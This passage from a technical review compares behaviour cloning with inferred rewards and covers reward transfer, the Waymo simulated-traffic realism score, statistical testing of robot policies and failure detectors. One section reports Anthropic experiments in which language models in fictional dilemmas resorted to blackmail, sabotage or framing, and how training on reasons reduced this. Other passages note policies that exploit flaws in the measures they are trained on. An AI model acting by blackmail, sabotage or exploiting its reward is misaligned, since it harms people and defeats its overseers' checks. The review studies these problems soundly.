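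*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the environments also have to differ enough. In its example, an expert earns a point for each step spent in one of two states. In one training environment, chance alone decides the next state, so the expert's choices reveal nothing about the reward. In the other, a single action shifts the odds very slightly. The reward with its sign reversed explains the expert's behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions decide whether the agent stays in the rewarded state, an agent with the reversed reward tends to leave it.

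They measure the difference between two environments by an angle $\theta$, which is zero when some non-trivial change to the reward is harmless in both. The loss in any new environment is at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is how far the experts fall short of the best behaviour under the inferred reward, and $c$ depends on the task. Halving a small angle quadruples the bound. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound also grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so it may be too loose to use. With only one training environment, the guarantee covers only environments similar to it.

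In a test on a grid with wind, the experts faced a north wind in one environment and an east wind in the other. As the winds got stronger, the environments differed more and the inferred reward transferred better to a south wind. The test used between 1,000 and a million recordings.

A designer who can choose the training environments needs fewer demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then collects each new demonstration in the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for transfer. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In unseen environments, a further error remains if their best policies depend on parts of the reward that no training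 environment reveals.

The researchers generated environments with 20 states and five actions, and gave each method 100 recordings. The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments differed from each other about equally in one set and unevenly in the other.

| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
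| Reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy trained to imitate across varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward inferred from one environment did slightly worse than a cloned policy. When the training environments were equally different, even a single imitation policy came fairly close to the best reward, so variety in the recordings mattered more than the choice between a policy and a reward. When they were unevenly different, rotating through them was barely better than cloning in one environment, and most of the improvement came from choosing environments actively. The theory requires the initial cycle, but the version without it did slightly better in both columns.

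On 100 small mazes, active choice needed 20 recordings to do as well as rotation did with 100. It often selected mazes with no route to any goal. The simulated expert wanders evenly through such a maze, which shows that no reachable square is better than another. A person might stop instead, and an algorithm with the wrong behavioural rule would infer that the person likes standing still. The experiments assume that the designer knows the expert's rule and precision, and they cover only small environments.

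Errors in the inferred reward also carry over into the new plan, because the usual procedure treats that reward as correct when planning in the target environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead solve the equations for inferring the reward and for planning together. To a first approximation, this cancels the error caused by the estimate from the recordings failing to satisfy its own Bellman equation. Errors from limited data remain. The method showed the predicted advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment. It needs recordings that cover the situations the new policy will reach, and a convention for choosing among rewards that explain the recordings equally well.

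### Mistakes and missing reasons

A behaviour model repeats a mistake about as often as the demonstrator made it. Inferring a reward can remove mistakes, but only if the assumed rule relating reward to behaviour describes them well. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that, for some rules, even a small misspecification can make the inferred reward unreliable.

An apparent mistake may also have a reason that nobody recorded. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, gives the example of a commuter who has to drop a child at school before work and avoids a newly tolled road. The commuter may dislike the toll, have a deadline at the school, have no access to a vehicle, lack information or be avoiding other people's traffic. The apparent detour may also come from a gap in the GPS record. A flexible reward can account for all six explanations,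 but the commuter's response to removing the toll would depend on which one is correct. Tran and colleagues therefore want designers to model road connections, legal limits and recording errors separately from preferences.

Their review recommends different uses for each method:

- Behaviour cloning suits prediction and large simulations near the recorded situations. It doesn't suit welfare analysis, which estimates how much better or worse off a change would leave people.
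- Inverse reinforcement learning suits replanning for new destinations or networks, if the reward captures a stable preference and not a local feature of one city.
- Matching how often people visit each state and take each action suits simulating a realistic population in a known scenario. A match doesn't establish what the people want.

In transport, inferred rewards have predicted routes to unseen destinations, and planners have used them on road networks with hundreds of millions of states. Tran and colleagues find much less evidence about how well they predict responses to real interventions or transfer between networks.

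They also describe methods that learn from a mixture of good, poor and unlabelled recordings. The labels have to refer to an explicit objective or constraint, such as avoiding accidents, rather than a vague score for expertise. For example, a recording of a courier could be labelled "blocked the fire exit" but not "bad run".

### What a person can check

When there are only two routes, anyone can check the behaviour model's 70% figure against the log. A neural network that steers from camera images has no such short list of options, so an inspector has to test it in one situation after another.

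A reward can be much shorter than a behaviour model. The value of a minute is a single number that applies on every route, and a hospital manager can argue that it is too high. But 0.17 points per minute with $\beta=1$ and 0.085 with $\beta=2$ describe the same courier behaviour, so the number means little without the assumed precision $\beta$. Potential shaping can also make the reward for a single step misleading. Tran and colleagues warn against reading the raw outputs of a neural reward as economic utilities. They ask designers to fix the scale and report which differences between rewards the data determine.

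Even a readable reward doesn't show what the agent will do, because the behaviour also depends on the environment and the planner.

### What happens under optimisation

Suppose the hospital opens a shortcut through a ward that is ten minutes faster than route A. The recordings contain no evidence of a penalty for disturbing patients, because routes A and B both avoid the wards. With the time-based reward, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the courier will take the shortcut on 79% of trips, and a maximising agent takes it every time. The behaviour model never takes the shortcut, because nobody had used it when the designer made the recordings, and for the same reason it would never take a new shortcut that disturbed nobody.

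Maximisation makes such gaps worse because it favours options whose inferred reward is too high. Marklund and colleagues analyse this problem with proxies, and inferring the proxy from people doesn't remove it. Kang and colleagues warn that an imprecise reward can produce poor policies and unreliable predictions about changes.

A designer can also optimise a behaviour model too hard. If a courier makes ten independent choices on each trip and takes the more common option 70% of the time at each, only 2.8% of trips follow the more common option at every choice. An agent that always picks the most probable action takes that path every day. To preserve the recorded behaviour, it has to sample actions from the model's probabilities.

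### Actions and reasons in language models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has run experiments on the related choice between training on examples of good behaviour and training on the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

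Training a model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical considerations, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, to about 1%. But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

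Another dataset contained conversations in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing a dilemma. After training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations, the model did as well on the test as it did with 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and it did better on a broader audit. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that combining principles with demonstrations seems to work best.

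These results support recording more than actions, but they don't show that an inferred reward is better than a behaviour model. The models learned the reasons by imitating text, and nobody inferred a reward from their behaviour. The advice responses also went through a careful rewriting step. Without it, the misconduct rate was 19%, so the quality of the responses explains much of the gain.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could generalise to different values, so the alignment examples alone didn't determine what to do in new cases. Similarly, the courier's 70 recorded trips don't show whether speed or a smooth floor made route A attractive.

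### Conditions that favour each method

| Condition | Better choice |
|---|---|
| The agent will work where the designer made the recordings | Behaviour model |
| The mixture of actions is itself part of the wanted behaviour | Behaviour model |
| The designer has no usable model or simulator of the environment | Behaviour model |
| The policy is simple, but no simple reward explains it | Behaviour model |
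| A few known features explain choices in many states | Inferred reward |
| The environment will change, and recordings come from several sufficiently different environments | Inferred reward |
| Mistakes are random, and the designer knows roughly how they arise | Inferred reward |
| The environment will change a lot, and all recordings come from one place | Neither alone |

The last case is common, and combining a behaviour model with a simple hand-written reward can help. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human driving in 3,200 recorded traffic scenes from Boston. They then adapted it to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road, without using recordings of Singapore drivers. Their method, NOMAD, built a simulator from the city's map, speed limits and traffic density, and let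 copies of the policy drive all the cars. The reward gave each car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracted 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.

To keep the driving humanlike, the training objective also subtracted 0.08 times the KL divergence between the clone and the agent's policy, with the clone as the first argument. For the courier, this penalty preserves the 70/30 split if both routes have the same reward. If route A gives 1 point more, the agent still takes route B on about 2% of trips, because never taking it would make the divergence infinite.

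| Policy in Singapore | Reaches its goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Boston clone | 42.25% | 0.680 |
| Clone of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55.49% | 0.701 |
| Boston clone adapted with NOMAD | 87.28–94.27% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human driving, converted to the same coarse actions | 88.26% | 0.806 |

The realism score compares how the cars move with how local drivers move. The ranges for NOMAD cover the best trade-offs found during training. Converting to coarse actions probably causes many of the failures in the last row, so NOMAD's higher success rate doesn't mean it drives better than people.

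Failures fell from 57.7% to 7.7%. Most of this drop came from failures that involved leaving the road, which fell from 36.0% to 0.9%. Both parts of the hybrid mattered. A policy trained from scratch with the reward alone succeeded almost every time but drove less realistically. Further practice in a simulated Boston helped much less than practice on the Singapore map. A policy that also used Singapore recordings was only modestly better than NOMAD.

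In the main evaluation, copies of the same policy controlled every moving car, so the results are little evidence of how the policy would cope with Singapore's human drivers. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a map doesn't capture local driving customs. Because they wrote the reward themselves, the study is evidence for adding a reward to a behaviour model, but not for inferring one.

Tran and colleagues propose a different approach, which has not yet been fully tested. The designer specifies the possible actions, the main trade-offs and the effects of congestion, and uses machine learning to estimate how preferences vary between people and situations. This keeps the parts a planner needs to change, such as a toll or a closed road, separate from the parts fitted to data.

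A designer can also use different methods for different operating modes. If the courier's recordings cover dry and wet floors but not icy ones, the designer can clone the dry and wet policies and plan the icy one from an inferred reward, because the Bayesian control rule accepts policies from both sources. The dry and wet recordings serve as the two training environments for the reward, so how much the designer can trust the icy policy depends on how differently the courier had to behave on the two floors.

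## Testing the agent and its specification

A robot that uses cloned behaviour on dry and wet floors and plans its behaviour on ice can fail because of a poor clone, a wrong hypothesis about the floor or a bad reward. Its designer needs to test whether the behaviour model fits recordings left out of its training, whether the agent meets its specification when it acts, and whether the specification describes what people want.

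Passing one of these tests doesn't settle the others, as three versions of the delivery robot show:

| Robot | Fits held-out recordings? | Meets its specification? | Is the specification what people want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-floor clone on a damp floor, slipping on 12% of runs instead of 4% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clone that blocks the fire exit as often as the couriers did | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot that meets a hand-written target of 80% fast runs, although the couriers drove fast on only 60% | No | Yes | Possibly |

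The first robot has an accurate model of the couriers but a wrong model of the floor. The second does exactly what its designer specified. The third fails the first test, but that doesn't matter if the hospital wants deliveries to be faster than its couriers made them.

### Scoring simulated traffic against recordings

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge addresses the first question and part of the second. Waymo tests its self-driving cars among simulated road users, which have to react realistically. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because a replayed driver keeps to the recorded path even if the self-driving car now brakes in front of it. The replayed driver therefore seems much more aggressive than a real one. Simulated drivers that follow simple hand-written rules, by contrast, give way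 too readily.

Each test scene starts with about one second of recorded traffic. An entrant's model then simulates 32 possible 8-second futures for every car, cyclist and pedestrian, in steps of a tenth of a second. The rules require a closed loop, meaning the model bases each step on the positions it has just simulated.

Only one recorded future exists for each scene, so the challenge can't compare the recorded and simulated distributions directly. It measures how probable the recorded future is under the simulated ones. For each road user, the scoring program collects a feature such as speed from all 32 futures and all 80 steps, and sorts the 2,560 values into a histogram. If $h(x_t)$ is the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value at step $t$, and the recording has $T$ valid steps, the score for that feature is

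$$m=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln h(x_t)\Big)$$

Suppose a recorded car waits for 4 seconds and then drives at a steady speed for 4 seconds. A model that reproduces this in every simulated future puts half of the speeds in each of two histogram bins and scores 0.5. If the simulated car waits for 6 of the 8 seconds instead, the model scores $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}\approx0.43$. Even a perfect copy scores less than 1, because the histogram ignores when each speed occurred.

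The original challenge had nine features. Four describe motion, such as speed and turning. Three describe interactions: the distance to the nearest object, the time until a collision at current speeds, and whether a collision occurs. The other two are the distance to the edge of the road and whether the road user leaves it. The final score, called the realism meta-metric, is a weighted average over features and scenes.

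The winning entry in 2023 scored 0.5168, as Wang, Zhao and Yi (2023) report in *Multiverse Transformer*. Waymo improved its calculation of collisions and road departures in December 2023, according to its *Sim Agents (v0)* page. Under the corrected version, the same entry scored 0.645 with no change in its driving, and an exact copy of the recordings scored 0.722. The 2025 version adds red-light violations, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. The highest published score on that version appears to be 0.7865, which Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) achieved with a simulator called AutoWorld.

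| Entry | 2023 version | Corrected version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.2576 | 0.287 | 0.3985 |
| Winner of 2023 | 0.5168 | 0.645 | – |
| Exact copy of the recordings | – | 0.722 | – |
| AutoWorld | – | – | 0.7865 |

The constant-speed score in the last column comes from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), which also lists an older learned simulator at 0.6988. Even the trivial constant-speed baseline gained 0.14 points between 2023 and 2025, so the rise from 0.5168 to 0.7865 overstates the progress. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

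The early results show that a model can fit recordings well and still act badly. One 2023 entry came closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 1.08 metres for its best future, compared with 1.68 metres for the winner, yet its realism score was only 0.392. Montali and colleagues also tested a model trained to predict paths from recorded histories. It scored 0.575 when it made a new plan twice a second, but 0.338 at ten times a second. Planning more often probably fed the model's own errors back into its predictions more often, even though it should help a driver react.

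*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another fault that recordings can hide. A car may brake for an obstacle that the recording vehicle couldn't see. The log then contains the braking without its cause, and a model trained on it may learn to stop for no reason. Those stops would count as a good fit in a comparison with similar logs. AutoWorld tries to recover some of the missing causes by learning from raw laser scans as well as from the positions of other road users.

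### What separate histograms miss

Separate histograms of speed and distance don't show which speeds occur at which distances. Suppose one car drives at 10 metres per second when the nearest object is 20 metres away, and at 2 metres per second when it is 3 metres away. Another car does the reverse. If each spends half its time in each situation, their speed and distance histograms are identical. The time until a collision combines speed and distance, so it would reveal this difference, but the score has no such feature for most combinations of quantities.

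The histograms also ignore order. A car that waits for 4 seconds and then enters a crossing has the same speed histogram as one that enters immediately and then stops for 4 seconds. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse shows a similar problem with how the score treats collisions. The score records only whether a simulated future contains a collision, so ten collisions count the same as one. On recordings without collisions or road departures, an exact copy scored 0.82. Adding one collision to every future reduced this to 0.57, while adding a collision at every step of one future hardly changed it.

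A mistake in the recordings can therefore become part of the target. In 5,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset, Cornelisse found apparent collisions in 4.2% of the trajectories and road departures in 16.3%. She attributes almost all the collisions to labelling errors, because the data comes from ordinary driving. She then scored a hypothetical policy that drove exactly like the recorded people but never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, well below a policy that also copied the errors, and would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

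Learned simulators show the same conflict. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the best realism score, 0.755, but collided more and completed fewer trips than the models trained mainly by practice. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues added hand-written safety rules to a simulator, its collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2% and its realism score fell from 0.7647 to 0.7611. A designer who wants simulated traffic to include human mistakes may prefer the higher realism score, but someone choosing how a real car should drive probably wouldn't.

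The score becomes weaker evidence once a designer trains on it. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as a reward and reaches 0.7857, almost the same as AutoWorld. Its gain may come from better driving, from exploiting what the score ignores, or both. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) recommends judging a policy with a measure that was not used to train it. In one method he describes, the imitation reward is highest if the simulated hand never touches the object, because contact pushes the hand off the recorded movement.

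Other measures can fill some of these gaps. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes measures that check all road users together, such as whether any two collide and how closely a single simulated future matches all their recorded paths. If the agents have conflicting interests, their designer also has to test exploitability. Montali and colleagues suggest running each simulator with a self-driving car that the entrant doesn't control, to test whether the simulated road users react well to unfamiliar behaviour.

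### How much a few physical trials show

An agent's success rate in simulation can be far higher or lower than its success rate on a physical robot. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and in 47 of 50 on the real robot arm. But physical trials are slow, and researchers often run only a few. Only 70 of the 113 methods in his survey have a stated number of trials. When researchers report the number of trials per task or condition, the most common number is 10.

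A confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are compatible with the result. For $n$ independent trials with an observed success rate $\hat p$, Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

For 95% confidence, $z\approx1.96$. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, this interval doesn't shrink to a single point when every trial succeeds.

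| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% |

A robot that succeeds in ten out of ten trials could still fail more than a quarter of the time. At a success rate of 50%, where the interval is widest, it takes about 100 trials to get a margin of error of ten percentage points and about 380 to get one of five points.

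A specification that is a distribution needs more testing than a single success rate does. If the delivery robot drives fast on 80 of 100 dry-floor runs, its true share of fast runs could be anywhere from 71% to 87%. The designer needs another 100 runs for the wet floor, because pooling the results would hide errors in opposite directions. Rare events are even harder to test, because a robot that doesn't block the fire exit in 100 runs may still block it more often than the couriers, who blocked it on 1% of their runs.

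Comparing two policies also takes more trials than most studies run. According to Abuelsamen, a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate generally isn't statistically detectable with 20 trials per policy. It helps to match the trials by starting both policies from the same positions with the same objects. The designer can then ignore the pairs in which both succeed or both fail, and look at how often only one succeeds. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference with conventional reliability, assuming the policies have different outcomes in 30% of pairs. Nobody has yet run his full protocol, which would take 942 physical trials for two policies and three tasks, or about 16 hours at one minute per trial.

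### Stopping a test early

An evaluator who sees a large difference after 15 trials may want to stop, and one who sees an unclear result after 50 may want to add more. Neither is valid with an ordinary statistical test, which limits the risk of a false positive to, say, 5% only if the evaluator looks at the results once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. If the evaluator compared two equally good policies ten times with fresh data each time, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%. Keeping the earlier data and adding to it lowers this figure, but it remains above 5%.

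Sequential tests account for checking the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test that compares two policies whose trials either succeed or fail. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of declaring one policy better when it isn't. After each pair of trials, STEP uses only the number of pairs so far and each policy's number of successes. A rule computed in advance assigns these counts to one of three decisions: declare the new policy better, declare the old one better, or continue testing.

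To construct the rule, STEP divides the acceptable risk evenly among the pairs of trials. For each number of pairs, it then solves a linear program that makes the set of stopping combinations as large as possible. The constraint is that when two policies are equally good, the chance of a false decision must not exceed the risk allotted so far, whatever success rate they share. If the evidence is still unclear after the maximum number of pairs, STEP makes no decision.

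Snyder and colleagues tested this on physical robots. In a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have reached the right decision after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on whether the evaluator had set the maximum at 50 trials or as high as 500. In a harder comparison, where the task was to place a carrot on a plate, the policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and none of the sequential tests reached a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best competing sequential tests, with the largest reduction in a simulated task where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time.

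STEP treats a robot that completes 90% of a task the same as one that never moves. N-SCORE, an extension by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Success*, accepts any graded score $r$ between 0 and 1. It begins with an evidence value $X=1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

$$X\;\leftarrow\;X\,\big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

The factor $\xi$, between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, $X$ doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of error can therefore stop as soon as $X$ reaches 20. For example, if the new policy always scores 0.9, the old one always scores 0.5 and $\xi$ stays at 0.5, each pair multiplies $X$ by 1.2, and the test stops after 17 pairs.

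In evaluations with more than 4,500 physical trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than ordinary tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success or failure. Abuelsamen cites one comparison that took 80 trials when scored as success or failure and 18 with graded scores. This reduction depends on a sensible scoring scheme. If a robot gets 0.9 for carrying a tray to the ward and then dropping it, even a statistically sound test may pick the wrong robot.

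### When the tested agent keeps changing

All these calculations assume that every trial tests the same policy. But an adaptive agent changes as it learns, so the agent that passed the test isn't quite the one that works afterwards. If the designer resets the delivery robot's beliefs before each trial, the trials show only how it behaves at first, when it drives fast 45% of the time. If the robot keeps its beliefs between trials, the later trials show how it behaves when it is nearly certain that the floor is dry. Neither test shows how it behaves after somebody mops the floor.

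To test how the robot adapts, the designer has to treat a whole period of use as one trial. Each trial could start from the initial beliefs and include 100 deliveries and a change of floor. A margin of error of ten percentage points then takes about 100 trials, or 10,000 deliveries, most of which the designer would have to simulate. Convergence guarantees can't replace these trials, because they only describe where the robot ends up if one of its modes is right, and the designer also needs to know how many times it slips before then.

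Updates to the policy also need testing. Gao and colleagues state that newly trained parameters require validation before release, and that adapting to new conditions may not preserve earlier abilities. A designer who retrains a robot on icy floors should therefore test it again on dry and wet ones. A robot can also change without new parameters, by storing new records or skills in memory, so retesting only after retraining would miss some changes.

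Repeated testing brings back the problem of repeated looks. Suppose a robot receives a harmful update every week and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly approving one. Over a year, the chance that at least one harmful update gets through is about 93%. Small losses can also go undetected if the designer compares each version only with the one before it. If ten updates each lower the success rate by two percentage points, the total drop is 20 points, but a test with 100 trials would probably miss each individual drop. It is safer to also compare every version with a fixed reference.

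If a designer limits how far an updated agent can drift from a tested reference policy, part of the test result still applies. Suppose the KL divergence of the updated agent's trajectory distribution from the reference's, with the updated agent first, is at most 0.02 nats. In an unchanged environment, a true success rate of 90% then can't fall below 83%, and a 1% rate of blocking the fire exit can't rise above 3.6%. These limits hold because merging trajectories into two groups, such as successes and failures, never increases the divergence. Divergence adds up over a run, so allowing 0.02 nats at each of ten steps could let the success rate fall to 67%.

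The limit can also prevent the adaptation it is supposed to make safe. The delivery robot's wet-floor behaviour diverges from its dry-floor behaviour by 1.15 nats in a single choice of speed. A robot limited to 0.02 nats from its dry-floor policy would have to keep driving fast on the wet floor. The limit should therefore be measured from the whole tested agent, including its rule for switching modes.

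Driving experiments give some support for staying near a reference. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, adding a regularising term raised the realism score of policies trained by playing against copies of themselves from 0.68 to 0.725. The score depended little on the amount of human data. NOMAD kept its Singapore policy close to a clone of Boston drivers. Both studies used a penalty, which discourages drift but doesn't firmly limit it, and both evaluated the policies after training rather than while they were still changing.

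### Detecting failures while the robot works

A robot can fail between tests, so designers add detectors that monitor each run. Failures are rare and expensive to collect, and a new kind of failure may not resemble earlier ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) therefore studies detectors for imitation policies that learn from successful runs only. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) studies how to predict when generative policies will fail.

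Such a detector needs a threshold and a warning score, which might measure how unfamiliar the camera images are or how much the policy's proposed actions vary. Conformal prediction is a general way to set the threshold. For example, the designer records the highest warning score in each of 99 successful runs not used in training, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If a later successful run comes from the same distribution, the chance that its highest score exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 runs, the designer can't set a finite threshold with this guarantee.

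The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A robot moving at its usual speed in a familiar corridor may block the fire exit without triggering the alarm. A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a robot that completes 1,000 successful runs a day, since it could produce 50 false alarms daily. The guarantee no longer holds once the agent adapts, because successful runs in a new mode may look unfamiliar. The designer then has to collect new successful runs and set the threshold again, ideally with a separate threshold for each operating mode.

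*SAFECAST* (2026) uses contrast sets, which are groups of closely matched examples, to train and calibrate failure detectors for policies that act on images and language. CRAFT, a 2026 method from Wang, Xiang and colleagues, lets a traffic simulator run freely and automatically labels its collisions, rule violations and implausible movements. A second network learns from these labels to give each possible next action a score $R$ between 0 and 1. While the simulator runs, CRAFT multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\beta R}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, and then normalises the results. This reduced collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2% without retraining the simulator. CRAFT can only learn about the kinds of failure that its labelling rules recognise, and experiments in simulated traffic don't show how well it would protect a physical robot.

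Each operating mode predicts what the agent should observe, so a mismatch with those predictions is another warning sign. The delivery robot's dry-floor mode predicts slips on 5% of fast runs, but on the damp floor the robot slips on 15%. The designer can monitor this with a sequential test like N-SCORE. The evidence starts at 1, triples after each slip on a fast run ($0.15/0.05$), and falls by about 11% after each clean one ($0.85/0.95$). The test raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 20. On a dry floor, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%. On the damp floor, it happens after about 49 fast runs on average. The robot's own beliefs would never raise this alarm. The designer has to choose in advance a slip rate worth detecting, here 15%.

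### Asking people about the specification

An agent can pass every test described so far and still do something nobody wants, because those tests all assume the specification is correct. To test the specification itself, a designer has to ask people about its consequences. One way is to sample trajectories from it and show them to experts, such as nurses who work in the corridors where the robot will drive.

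A random sample may miss rare problems. If the specification has the robot block the fire exit on 1% of runs, 100 sampled trajectories have a 63% chance of including an example, and it takes about 300 to raise the chance to 95%. The designer should also add trajectories chosen because they are extreme or unlike the rest. Experts also need to see how often each behaviour occurs. A fast run and a slow run may each look fine, but experts can't tell from them whether the robot drives fast on 80% of runs or on 20%. It would also help to take the precautions Abuelsamen recommends for physical trials, which are to write down the criteria beforehand and to have someone other than their author score the runs without knowing which policy produced each one.

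Self-driving research already uses human judgement in this way. *SimWAM* (2026) reports results on a Waymo benchmark that concentrates on rare scenarios and uses both a Rater Feedback Score and the distance from the recorded path. As with the realism score, testing a policy trained to please the raters would require different raters or a different measure.

Experts can inspect the written specification as well as the agent's behaviour. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, use language models to turn a request such as "make the humanoid walk forward without falling" into a complete reinforcement learning task. They note that code can run without errors even if its states, actions, rewards and stopping conditions don't fit together. Their system logs every intermediate decision, such as the height at which the robot counts as fallen, so that an expert can read and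 correct it. Their evaluation was automatic and included no expert review, so it doesn't show how many mistakes an expert would catch.

Inspectors should read the code that trains the agent, because it may differ from the description. Abuelsamen compared papers on robot hands with their released code and found eight with values or terms that didn't match the code. One paper gives a weight to errors in an object's rotation, but its released code sets that error to zero. Running the code wouldn't reveal the difference, because the paper measures success only by the object's position. Abuelsamen stresses that the released code may differ from the version the researchers used, so a mismatch doesn't show that their results are wrong.

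Deliberately unusual scenarios can reveal requirements that nobody thought to write down. For the delivery robot, these could include a child in the corridor, a bed blocking both routes or a new shortcut through a ward. *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generates such scenarios for traffic. It looks for rare behaviour in recordings and transfers it to a road user in a similar situation in another scene. A designer can also steer a road user by sketching a path or describing a manoeuvre in words. Adding these controls to an existing simulator required at most 1% of the available control data and slightly improved the simulator's realism score.

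Scenarios drawn from recordings can't include unrecorded behaviour, so designers also need invented ones. To estimate how often the robot will fail in use, they need to account for how often each kind of scenario occurs. If an unusual kind occurs in one run in 1,000 and the robot fails in 30% of those runs, those failures affect 0.03% of all runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the failures are. Unusual conditions can also change which policy looks best. In one benchmark that Abuelsamen reviews, the policy that led under normal conditions lost its lead when several conditions changed at once.

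A designer can also build separate specifications from different demonstrators and compare them. Suppose one group of couriers drove fast on 80 of 100 dry-floor runs and another on 60 of 100. This difference is unlikely to be chance, though it easily could be if the counts were 8 of 10 and 6 of 10. The specification therefore depends on whom the designer recorded, and somebody has to decide which group the robot should follow. The most useful situations to show the hospital's staff are those where the two specifications lead to the most different behaviour. Agreement between the groups is weaker evidence, because both may have learned the same bad habit from the same supervisor.

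Few experiments have tested how well any of these checks on a specification works. The experiment with clones of Boston and Singapore drivers comes close to comparing demonstrators, but the researchers measured success and realism in Singapore and didn't ask people there which way of driving they preferred. The benchmarks for fit and performance use thousands of scenes and trials, but for the third question a designer has no comparable figures on how many experts to ask, how many trajectories to show them or how often they would overlook a serious fault.
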